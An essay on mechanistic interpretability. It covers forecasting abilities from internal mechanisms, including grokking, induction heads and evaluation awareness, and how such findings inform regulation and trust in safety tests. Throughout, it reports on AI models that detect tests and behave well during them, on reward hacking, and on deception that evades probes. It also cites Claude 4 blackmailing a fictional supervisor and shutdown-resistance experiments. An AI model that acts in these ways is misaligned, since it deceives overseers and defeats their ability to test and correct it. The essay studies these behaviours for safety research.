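Developers make some safety decisions before training a model, such as which abilities to test for and which safeguards to build. They can't verify the model at that stage, but researchers may be able to anticipate parts of it from mechanisms found in existing models. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda compares such knowledge to scientific laws, which would let people extrapolate from current systems to future ones.

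Developers can forecast a larger model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, because loss falls smoothly as models grow. Individual abilities can appear much more suddenly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) cites a finding that 30% more parameters can be enough for a model to start reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. If abilities can appear this abruptly, tests of a smaller or half-trained model provide little assurance about the final one. But the mechanism behind an ability might develop gradually, and researchers could then detect it before the ability appears.

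A mechanism found in one model can help predict a later model's behaviour only if it recurs in the later model and affects behaviour that matters. A feature that controls deception in one model is no use for forecasting if the next model deceives people by some other means. A mechanism for completing repeated phrases might appear in every language model and still not help researchers predict deception.

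### Modular addition

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

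The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock with 113 hours. To add $b$ to $a$, it rotates from $a$ by the angle for $b$, and passing the top of the circle takes care of the remainder. It then scores each possible answer $c$ using waves of the form:

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The network adds up waves at five frequencies. Each wave peaks when $c$ is the correct answer, so the waves reinforce one another there, and they tend to cancel elsewhere. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

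This gave them two ways to measure progress during training. Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies, so this loss falls as the general method develops. Excluded loss is the network's error on the training pairs when it can't use those frequencies, so this loss rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Change in the measures | What the network was doing |
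|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall | Memorising the training pairs |
| 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat | Building the general method |
| 9,400–14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling and test loss suddenly drops | Discarding the memorised answers |

The general method was therefore developing for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. But nobody used the measures to predict the jump. The researchers had to analyse the finished network to learn which five frequencies to track, then apply the measures to saved copies from earlier in training. They also had no threshold for predicting when the jump would come.

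Barez and colleagues describe a later theory by Varma and colleagues, in which memorised answers compete with the general method and a training penalty on large weights favours whichever is more efficient. Varma's team used this theory to predict that a network could lose its general method if its training continued on too little data, and that some networks would make a late jump to only partial accuracy. New training runs confirmed both predictions, but only on small artificial problems. Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to training large language models.

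### Induction heads

Induction heads in language models are a more realistic example. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

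Completing a repeated sequence takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" records that it followed "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head attends to the token with that record, "Dursley", and raises its probability of coming next. The method works for any pair of tokens, even if they never appeared together in training. It can also make the model worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter".

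*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured learning from context by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models' advantage on the later token rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and it then stayed about the same.

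A mechanism that forms at the same time as an ability gives no advance warning of it. The coincidence also leaves the cause uncertain. For example, models might learn at that point to combine their layers in general, which could produce induction heads and other mechanisms for using context. To test their explanation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. Each token has a key, a vector that attention heads use to find it, and they let the model blend this with the key of the token before:

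$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the blending weight $\sigma(\alpha)$, which is between 0 and 1. Blending replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is now enough for induction. If induction heads cause the gain in learning from context, one-layer models should now show the gain and deeper models might show it earlier, and both happened.

The original discovery came from observing training, but the architecture experiment tested a prediction derived from the mechanism. The prediction covered whether the gain would appear and whether its timing would shift earlier or later, but not exactly when it would occur. For small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues have strong causal evidence, because removing the induction heads removed almost all learning from context. For large models they have mainly correlations, sometimes from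 only 15 points in training.

### An alarm tested on new runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used the previous-token head as an early warning of induction. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, differing only in random seed. He also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, because either their data contained no repetition or they had only one layer.

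The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the model acquired the ability, about 15% of the training time. It also ranked the 30 runs almost perfectly by when they would acquire it (correlation 0.977). The best possible threshold on the loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Early improvements in copying, which an observer could measure without looking inside the model, gave no information about when a run would acquire the ability.

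Howe then trained new models without changing his forecasting rule. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The rule produced no false alarms in the six new runs where induction was impossible.

He found two ways to break the rule. In a language where the previous token was useful for its own sake, the alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Requiring an early behavioural sign of copying as well eliminated these false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one:

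$$1.11\,t_{\text{alarm}} \;\leq\; t_{\text{ability}} \;\leq\; 1.36\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

For an alarm at step 5,000, the rule predicts that the ability will appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule held in all five runs at a new learning rate.

Unlike the grokking measures, Howe's work made a forecast that could have failed. But it covers only one ability in very small models, and he registered his predictions in his own public repository, not with a third party. A frontier developer would also struggle to copy the method, because it usually has one large training run, no comparison runs in which the ability is impossible, and no known precursor for most of the abilities it worries about. The false alarms matter here too, since a structure needed for a dangerous ability may form for a harmless purpose.

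### Do the mechanisms recur?

Howe also examined saved copies of public models from three families: Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. In all seven sets of copies, the previous-token head appeared before the copying ability. One copy of OLMo-2, saved after a billion training tokens, had the head but not the ability. All five Pythia models acquired the ability at about the same point in training, but they shared the settings thought to control its timing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

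Induction heads also seem to do similar work in models of different sizes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing them from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, while the largest became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The largest model's remaining ability suggests that bigger models may have additional ways to do the task, though one experiment can't establish a trend.

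A change of architecture is a harder test of predictions about later models. Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a running summary of the text and has no attention heads. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba's internal states become similar at matching points in a repeated sequence, a sign of induction, although Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers do. A detector built to find attention heads would miss induction in Mamba even though the function recurs there.

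Researchers may sometimes be able to work out how a mechanism changes with the training set-up. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) find that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so an induction head would take about four times as long to emerge if the context length doubled. This is close to the kind of law Nanda hoped for, but they derived it for a minimal task and a modified transformer.

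Mechanisms can also change within a single training run. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which the algorithm stays the same but different components come to carry it out. Some induction heads later turn into heads that represent the task shown by a set of examples. An explanation that is correct for one saved copy of a model may therefore be wrong for a later one. Studies of repeated runs are more encouraging, since most runs develop similar representations at similar times, though some differ substantially.

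Induction is a favourable case for prediction because it is simple and useful for almost any text. Researchers have also found similar persona features in several models, but evaluation awareness has proved harder to extrapolate. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 15 models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that the signal grows with model size as a power law, and proposes using this to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

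In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurements with more sizes of Qwen 2.5, and with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. In the table below, a probe score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. Depth runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. The last column gives the model's accuracy when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use.

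| Model | Best probe score | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.69 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.75 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.73 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.59 | 0.30 | 51% |

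Neither family follows the power law. In the largest Qwen models, the best layer also moves from near the end of the network to near the start, so a researcher who monitored the same relative depth in each size could miss the signal. A strong probe score also does not mean that the model can use the information when asked.

Chaudhary and colleagues had also found that Qwen didn't fit the trend, but they left it out of their main analysis because they suspected that its training data included test questions. Manek found no sign that Qwen had memorised the relevant questions, though his checks couldn't rule out broader familiarity with AI testing. Excluding Qwen therefore made the law look more general than the evidence allowed. Manek's results for three sizes of Gemma are too few to establish an opposite law. The outputs of later Claude models have expressed more suspicion of tests, but this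 doesn't confirm the forecast because the models' training changed along with any change in size.

### Forecasts of unsafe behaviour

Researchers have had more success predicting what a small amount of further training will do to an existing model. For example, they can use persona features to predict emergent misalignment, and Barez and colleagues describe how to use persona vectors to screen data before training. Researchers measure how strongly the data aligns with the vector for a trait such as malice, then flag datasets or individual examples likely to induce that trait.

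*From Data to Behavior* (2026) also predicts unwanted behaviour from a model's internal representations of the training data. The method amplifies weak signals in these representations and measures how often the model then gives unsafe answers. It predicted lower risk for data on safety topics, and models trained on such data did give fewer unsafe answers. However, the predictions depend on the strength of amplification, and too much amplification makes the model incoherent before the unwanted behaviour appears.

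Developers can check such predictions by running the training. But the later model in these cases is a fine-tuned version of the current one, so most of its mechanisms carry over. Predicting the behaviour of a new model trained from scratch is much harder. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations of early warning from a model's internals are retrospective. In one, attention heads that track grammar formed before the model's grammar scores improved. In another, mechanisms for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued. In both cases the researchers already knew which ability to look for.

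Forecasts based on a model's internals also need to be compared with methods that use only behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Snell and colleagues that fine-tunes small models on a task to predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. Jones and colleagues predict rare harmful behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, by extrapolating from a small sample of queries to as many as a thousand times more. Some sudden jumps in ability also disappear under a better measure, because a test that accepts only perfect answers can show a jump even when the probability of the correct answer has been rising smoothly. In that case, the developer needs a finer test more than a probe.

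A useful warning must also change what the developer does. Barez and colleagues propose setting an acceptable range for an internal measure before training starts. If the measure leaves that range, the developer could change the training data or return to an earlier saved copy of the model, then test whether the problem comes back. No published system does all of this at scale.

### Whether forecasting speeds up capabilities

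People who understand how an ability forms may also learn how to produce it sooner. As a small example, the architecture change that Olsson and colleagues made to test a theory about induction heads also made models learn from context earlier in training. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists guidance for architecture design among the benefits of interpretability, because it could narrow the search for improvements and save labour and computing. Someone who thinks safety research needs more time would see faster progress as a drawback.

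In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends interpretability against the charge that it never improves anything. He argues that the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, naming H3 and BASED. He also writes that he still has no success story in AI safety to point to. Together, the two statements support the objection, though Potts was writing in August 2025, before Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

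The evidence that induction heads influenced Mamba is weaker. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) cites Olsson and colleagues and uses induction as a test. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer model on sequences of 256 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 1,048,576. Mamba solved the task perfectly, which they attribute to its ability to remember the relevant token and ignore the rest. This shows that interpretability gave them a way to evaluate the architecture, but it doesn't show that the design came from interpretability.

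The induction task may indirectly influence the design of later models, because architects who repeatedly test their designs on a task are likely to favour those that do well on it. *Geometric SSM* (2025), which proposes another state-space design, credits the task to Mamba and to an earlier paper by Fu and colleagues, who developed H3. It also introduces a harder version, in which the model must recognise a sequence of several tokens before recalling what came next.

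One reply is that the designers of these architectures would have managed without interpretability. Recalling what followed an earlier word is a natural thing to test in a language model, so people might have devised the test anyway. Orgad and colleagues also cite a citation study which found that interpretability papers have mostly conceptual influence. Most papers that cite interpretability work don't credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. This suggests that interpretability has done little to speed up progress in capabilities, but it also weakens the claim that interpretability findings change how developers make models safe.

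A better reply is that some findings, such as an activation direction associated with being tested, help evaluators more than model designers. Developers could withhold findings that help designers more, such as a mechanism for recalling long texts, but outside researchers would then be unable to check those findings or use them in forecasts.

Faster changes in architecture would also make forecasting harder. Howe's alarm depends on an attention head, and Mamba has no attention heads. If findings about transformers help people replace them, researchers will have to look for the precursors again in the new architecture.

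## Informing law, regulation and company policy

Interpretability research can also influence people who don't train models, such as legislators and regulators. Its findings can be evidence of a risk, as when researchers show that a model passed a safety test partly because it recognised the test. Its methods can make legal requirements feasible. For example, a law requiring companies to search models for hidden goals is useful only once somebody knows how to do so. The hope of better methods can also justify funding research, or delaying powerful systems until the methods are ready.

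A crude technique applied to one model can provide evidence of a risk, but a legal requirement needs a method that many companies can use and an inspector can check. A government can also fund interpretability research in the hope of useful results, without having learned anything from it.

### Amodei's case for urgency

Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, uses all three arguments. He thinks the dangers of AI systems are hard to prove because the systems are opaque. Researchers have made models deceive people in somewhat artificial experiments, but they can't catch a model "red-handed" in deceitful thoughts. The rest of the case is theoretical, and some people find it compelling while others find it laughable. Amodei sympathises with both reactions. Better evidence from inside the models could settle the dispute and make it easier to win support for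 precautions.

In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025), Dario Amodei describes the long-term aim of a "brain scan" for models that would probably detect a wide range of faults, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He expected such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4 under Anthropic's policy at the time. In an early trial, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

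Amodei nevertheless opposed legally requiring these scans, "at least at this stage", because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which ones behaved more responsibly.

Amodei asked for controls on chip exports to China. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If export controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

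A two-year delay would be long enough only if research goes quickly. It would move a system due in 2027 to 2029, but if reliable diagnosis took even five years, it would not arrive until 2030. The delay would be long enough if Anthropic met its own goal of detecting most model problems reliably by 2027. But neither measure depends on interpretability succeeding. Amodei considers both good ideas in their own right, and a disclosure rule would be useful even if companies had only behavioural tests to report.

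Anthropic itself began making this kind of disclosure later in 2025, with its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its published audits fall well short of the scan Amodei described, and have mostly helped people judge how far to trust behavioural tests.

### American plans and research programmes

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. According to the plan, experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI systems hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme, and that the national research strategy prioritise interpretability. It also proposes a hackathon where academics would test AI systems for transparency and other properties.

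This is the argument from hope. The passage cites no danger that researchers found inside a model and requires nothing of AI companies. Amodei wanted time to understand powerful systems before anyone deployed them, whereas the plan's goal is breakthroughs that would let the government use AI more fully in national security.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, sets out the research problems for a programme that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. The problems came partly from a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Universities will get access to large models and the computing power to study them.

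One of the five interpretability problems is to show which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. Another is to find the causes of failures in long tasks without access to the model's internals. Some of the "interpretability" money will therefore fund purely behavioural research, so the government would be investing less in studying models' internals than the size of the programme suggests.

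The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to favour interpretable AI in its purchases, especially for high-stakes uses. This policy would be feasible only if officials had a way to tell which of two products was more interpretable.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement, supports interpretability research more conditionally. It says it is unclear how much unique practical value there is in techniques for studying a model's internal mechanisms, and that the main goal should be to find out whether they improve on existing methods. It also notes that such techniques have supplemented alignment evaluations of some frontier systems, and that research on model personas might show how far good behaviour generalises. The document thus uses past findings to justify further research, but not yet any rule.

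### European rules on explanation and risk

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. People can easily mistake it for a duty to inspect models. Orgad and colleagues, for example, cite Article 86 when they write that the Act mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems, which is broader than the article's text.

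If a bank uses such a system to score loan applications and refuses someone a loan, it might explain that the system produced a low score, that an employee reviewed it, and that existing debts were the main reason for the refusal. Article 86 doesn't require the bank to examine the network's activations, and the bank may be unable to if it bought the system from another company. The article's protection for people affected by decisions doesn't depend on interpretability research, so it doesn't show any of the three uses of interpretability.

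Findings about unfaithful explanations could affect how authorities apply the right to explanation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. If a bank asked a language model why it gave an applicant a low score and passed on the answer, the applicant might challenge the wrong reason, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers was. A regulator could therefore refuse to accept such accounts without independent evidence.

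The law can also influence research. Amodei notes that rules requiring mortgage decisions to be explainable prevent lenders from using opaque models. This gives companies a commercial reason to develop interpretable ones.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with how developers examine their models. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists a lack of appropriate explainability or transparency as a possible source of systemic risk, so opacity is a reason for concern even if nobody has found a fault inside the model.

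Companies that sign the code promise to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, which the code defines as the forefront of research, beyond established best practice. The main measure on evaluations gives examples such as benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and model organisms (models with a deliberately created fault). It does not name interpretability, but the list is not exhaustive. If an interpretability method proved useful, signatories might have to use it without any change to the text. This is the clearest example in the official documents of how research could inform policy by showing what is feasible, though it is still only a possibility.

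The code requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators access to their most capable models on the market, including any chains of thought, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed. It also suggests using readable reasoning that represents the model's "inner workings" to make evaluations more accurate. As the cosine problem showed, an evaluator can't tell from the text alone whether the reasoning represents those workings. Checking this may require interpretability, although the code doesn't specify which technique to use.

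A finding about one company's model can also affect how another company tests its own. Before evaluating a model, signatories to the code gather "model-independent information", for example by reviewing research and forecasting trends, and use it to design their tests. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 would qualify, and it gives other developers reason to check whether their models recognise tests, an ability the code already lists as a possible source of risk. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether developers do this, because companies send their full risk reports to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

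The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, aims to give policymakers scientific evidence and, according to the Australian Government, makes no specific policy recommendations. heise's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, lists three reasons that managing the risks of models remains difficult: insufficient research into how they work, unpredictable new capabilities, and economic incentives that discourage companies from being transparent. The first is evidence of risk that comes from a gap in knowledge rather than a discovery about a model. A government could respond to that gap by funding research, as the United States did, or by restricting systems that nobody understands.

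### A test of usefulness to policy

Orgad and colleagues propose that an interpretability method matters to policy to the extent that it expands what regulators and safety teams can feasibly do. For example, a method might support safety audits or provide a simpler model that regulators could study in place of the original. It should cost less than blunt measures such as pausing deployment and produce results that people without technical training can understand. By this standard, even a deep insight has little value for policy if only a few specialists can use it.

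Steering against evaluation awareness partly meets the standard. A regulator who suspected that a model recognised its tests could already demand more realistic tests or delay the release. The regulator could now also ask the developer to suppress that awareness, repeat the tests and report both sets of results. This would probably cost far less than a delay, and the results would be easy to read.

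A rule on steering tests would be hard to write. Sonnet 4.5's results depended on which direction the researchers steered against. A developer free to choose the direction could pick one that gave a favorable result, so the rule would have to specify the directions, steering strength and controls. Specifications written for one model might not suit the next.

Showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would widen regulators' options much more, but Orgad and colleagues consider this problem largely unsolved even for models whose weights are public. Most interpretability methods also need direct access to weights and activations, which the developers of leading models usually keep private. Without a legal right to that access, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own analysis.

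Researchers have also not yet agreed on what counts as an adequate analysis. Barez and colleagues describe one group that wants a complete causal account of a model's computation and another that pursues monitoring and steering without one. This disagreement supports Amodei's reluctance in 2025 to mandate inspections, because a regulator who mandated them now would have to take a side.

The proposed test also leaves out some ways that findings affect policy. A discovery might persuade a government to require incident reports, which it could have done already. A finding that discredits a perfect test score leaves regulators with one less measure to rely on, but they are better off knowing this. The test would also count a cheap, easily understood audit that makes a new requirement feasible but fails to detect most dangerous models, so it should also require that the new measure reduces risk.

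### Whether demonstrations of behaviour are more persuasive

Policymakers may respond more to what a model does than to what happens inside it. Anyone can understand that Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor, but to understand a change in one of a model's features, a minister would have to learn what a feature is and then trust the researchers who labelled it.

The EU code gives this objection some support because most of the evaluation methods it lists as examples concern behaviour. Amodei's complaint that theoretical arguments have left many people unconvinced also supports it, since a vivid demonstration might convince them sooner than a mature science of interpretability would.

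Critics can dismiss a demonstration by arguing that the researchers set the model up to misbehave. They may be right, since clearer instructions were enough to make Gemini comply in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments. A law that cited the original behaviour as proof of a survival drive would have been hard to defend afterwards. Explaining why the model misbehaved can therefore help a demonstration withstand such criticism, and can stop policymakers from acting on a misleading one.

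Researchers reached that explanation by changing prompts, not by examining the model's internals. Evidence from the internals is more useful when the text gives no clue, as when steering reversed Sonnet 4.5's refusal to delete incriminating files. Policymakers could understand that result as a change in behaviour, even if they ignored the method.

Researchers could show one group of officials a demonstration alone and another group the same demonstration with an explanation of the model's internals. Some of the demonstrations should be misleading, to test whether the explanation makes officials better at judging evidence or just more willing to believe it.

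### False reassurance

In *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu propose that auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers use evidence from a model's internals. Developers would build models with separable parts and permanent records that link each decision to the computation behind it. An insurer could then base its price partly on how robust the safety-critical parts were. But partial explanations could make people trust an unsafe system. They also warn of "explanation theater", compelling stories about a model that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence.

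The paper describes how this can happen with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. A developer can manipulate a system so that SHAP gives harmless inputs the highest scores while the decision depends on a sensitive attribute. An auditor checking for racial discrimination in lending might see income and debt ranked highest and pass the system. Methods that examine the network itself are harder to fool in this way, but some research suggests that several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, so a company could present whichever one made its model look safest.

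Automation could make the problem worse. DARPA wants systems that explain models at a scale human experts can't manage, but warns that these systems may produce fluent, unfaithful explanations that lead people to trust a model too much. DARPA therefore asks in its guide that the explanations be verified continuously.

The harm from an imperfect internal audit depends partly on whether regulators use it alongside behavioural tests or in place of them. Suppose the tests catch 70 of every 100 dangerous models and the audit catches 50. With the tests alone, 30 dangerous models get through. Adding the audit reduces that to about 15 if the two checks fail independently, but replacing the tests with the audit raises it to 50. Companies will have an incentive to offer whichever check costs them less.

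Regulators could also measure how often auditors miss faults. The experiment Amodei describes, in which one team planted a fault for others to find, could become a regular test for auditors. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, as Smith and colleagues argue for deception, so the pass rate may overstate how well auditors find natural faults. Officials would still have some measure of auditors' reliability, and would not have to judge an audit only by how persuasive its explanation is.

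Findings that cast doubt on a test carry less of this danger because they give people reason to rely on it less. If the findings are wrong, they are more likely to cause needless delay. But the same experiment can give reasons for both alarm and reassurance, as Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 did. A regulator could accept the doubts about the test while asking for more evidence that the model is safe.

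### Segerie's case for coordination

Segerie, who in August 2023 disputed nearly every argument on Nanda's longlist, thinks coordination deserves priority over interpretability. With enough coordination, governments and developers could avoid catastrophe by agreeing not to build systems they can't control. No amount of interpretability offers the same protection, because a careless company could still release a model that everyone understood to be dangerous.

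Part of the argument is about where talented people choose to work. At one training programme for safety researchers in 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. Segerie would rather see more technical work that supports governance, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for auditing and licensing. Another worry is that interpretability encourages the belief that people must build powerful AI and then make it safe, when they could wait to build it.

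Companies and governments are unlikely to accept burdensome limits unless they agree that the danger is real, and each will want to know that the others are keeping their promises. Interpretability could provide evidence on both points. Rohin Shah's later view, for example, is that deep audits might ease the pressure on rivals to race. But governments can also coordinate on things that are much easier to observe than a model's goals, such as chips or the size of training runs. Export controls, which Amodei has requested, are one way a government can try to gain time without looking inside any model.

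A stronger reply is that developers who agreed to stop would eventually have to decide whether it was safe to continue, and they would need better ways to understand their systems than they have now. Segerie's own proposal, to wait a couple of decades and then reconsider, makes sense only if somebody does useful research in the meantime. Interpretability is one candidate, though the argument applies equally to any research that would help people decide whether to continue.

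People also can't move freely between interpretability and policy work. A specialist in neural networks might be a poor diplomat, and Segerie accepts that some researchers should continue with interpretability, particularly those with a strong comparative advantage in it. This argument is weaker for students who haven't yet specialised, and it doesn't count against the proposal that technical researchers build tests and audits for regulators. Whether those researchers should study model internals depends on whether doing so would give regulators something that behavioural methods can't.

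## How much an indirect finding should change confidence in a system

Someone deciding whether to release a model usually has test results, monitoring records and some analysis of the model's internals. Direct verification would add evidence about the model itself, while an indirect finding more often changes how much the other evidence should count. People can easily overreact to such a finding by treating a flawed test as worthless, or dismiss it because it proves nothing about the model in question. Simple arithmetic shows how much the finding should change their confidence.

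### Direct and indirect evidence compared

| Point of comparison | Direct verification | Indirect routes |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers must show | This system lacks the fault, even on inputs nobody has tried | One assumption about a training method, test, threat model or later model is sound or unsound |
| Tolerance for incomplete understanding | Low, because the fault could be in the part nobody understands | High, if people can check the finding in another way, such as by retraining the model and testing it |
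| If the model is deceptive | The model may hide the fault from its examiners | The model can't interfere with findings from other models, but may distort findings from its own internals |
| Whether the result carries over to the next model | The verdict does not, though the method might | It may, if the same mechanism recurs |
| Cost of a mistake | People trust a dangerous model or hold back a safe one | Anything from wasted effort to a bad training method or rule that affects many models |

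The standard for direct verification depends partly on the definition of the fault. Anthropic's August 2026 definition, which thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts a computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable. This includes scheming while the model produces a single token, even if the output looks harmless. Anthropic notes that full understanding might require interpretability tools that don't yet exist, so nobody could now verify that a model is free of misalignment in this sense. Even perfect tools might not be enough. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, judging whether some reasoning is misaligned can depend on how it generalises to other situations.

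Deception makes both direct verification and indirect findings less reliable. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) reports that probes can detect false statements with reasonable accuracy but struggle when the deception is sophisticated or when the model has been trained to evade them. An indirect finding from a deceptive model's own internals has the same weakness. A finding from an earlier, harmless model avoids it, because the later model could not have interfered with the experiment, but the finding may not apply to the later model. Evidence that mechanisms recur across models is mixed.

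The harm from a mistake varies a good deal among the indirect routes. A wrong finding about a test may cause a developer a few weeks of unnecessary work, while a wrong finding about training could lead several developers to adopt a method that hides misbehaviour, leaving all their models with the same flaw. These developers might still notice the flaw because they would be running their usual tests, whereas people who rely on a mistaken certificate of safety may drop the precautions that would have revealed the mistake.

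### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault. The developer believes that a test catches 80% of faulty models and gives a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. The model passes. With $F$ for a fault, $s$ for the share of faults the test catches and $a$ for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a fault remains:

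$$P(F \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{P(F)\,(1-s)}{P(F)\,(1-s) + \big(1-P(F)\big)(1-a)}$$

Of 1,000 such models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. The test passes 20 of the faulty models and 855 of the sound ones. Since 20 of the 875 models that pass are faulty, passing the test lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 10% to about 2.3%.

Interpretability researchers then discover that many faulty models can detect this test and behave well during it, so it catches only 30% of the faulty ones. Now 70 faulty models pass, along with the same 855 sound ones, so a model that passes has a 7.6% chance of being faulty.

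Suppose instead that the researchers made their discovery in another company's model, and the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it applies to its own. The test is then equally likely to catch 80% or 30% of faults, an average of 55%. On average, 45 faulty models pass, so a model that passes has a 45 in 900, or 5.0%, chance of being faulty.

| Belief about the test | Faulty models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
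|---|---|---|---|
| It catches 80% of faults | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| It catches 30% of faults | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| Either is equally likely | 45 | 855 | 5.0% |

The researchers found no fault in the developer's model, and the model's clean result hasn't changed. But that result is weaker evidence than the developer thought, so the chance of a fault more than triples if the finding certainly applies. The finding rightly reduces the developer's confidence, which was too high. Anyone who judged interpretability only by whether it made people more confident in a system's safety would count this finding as a failure.

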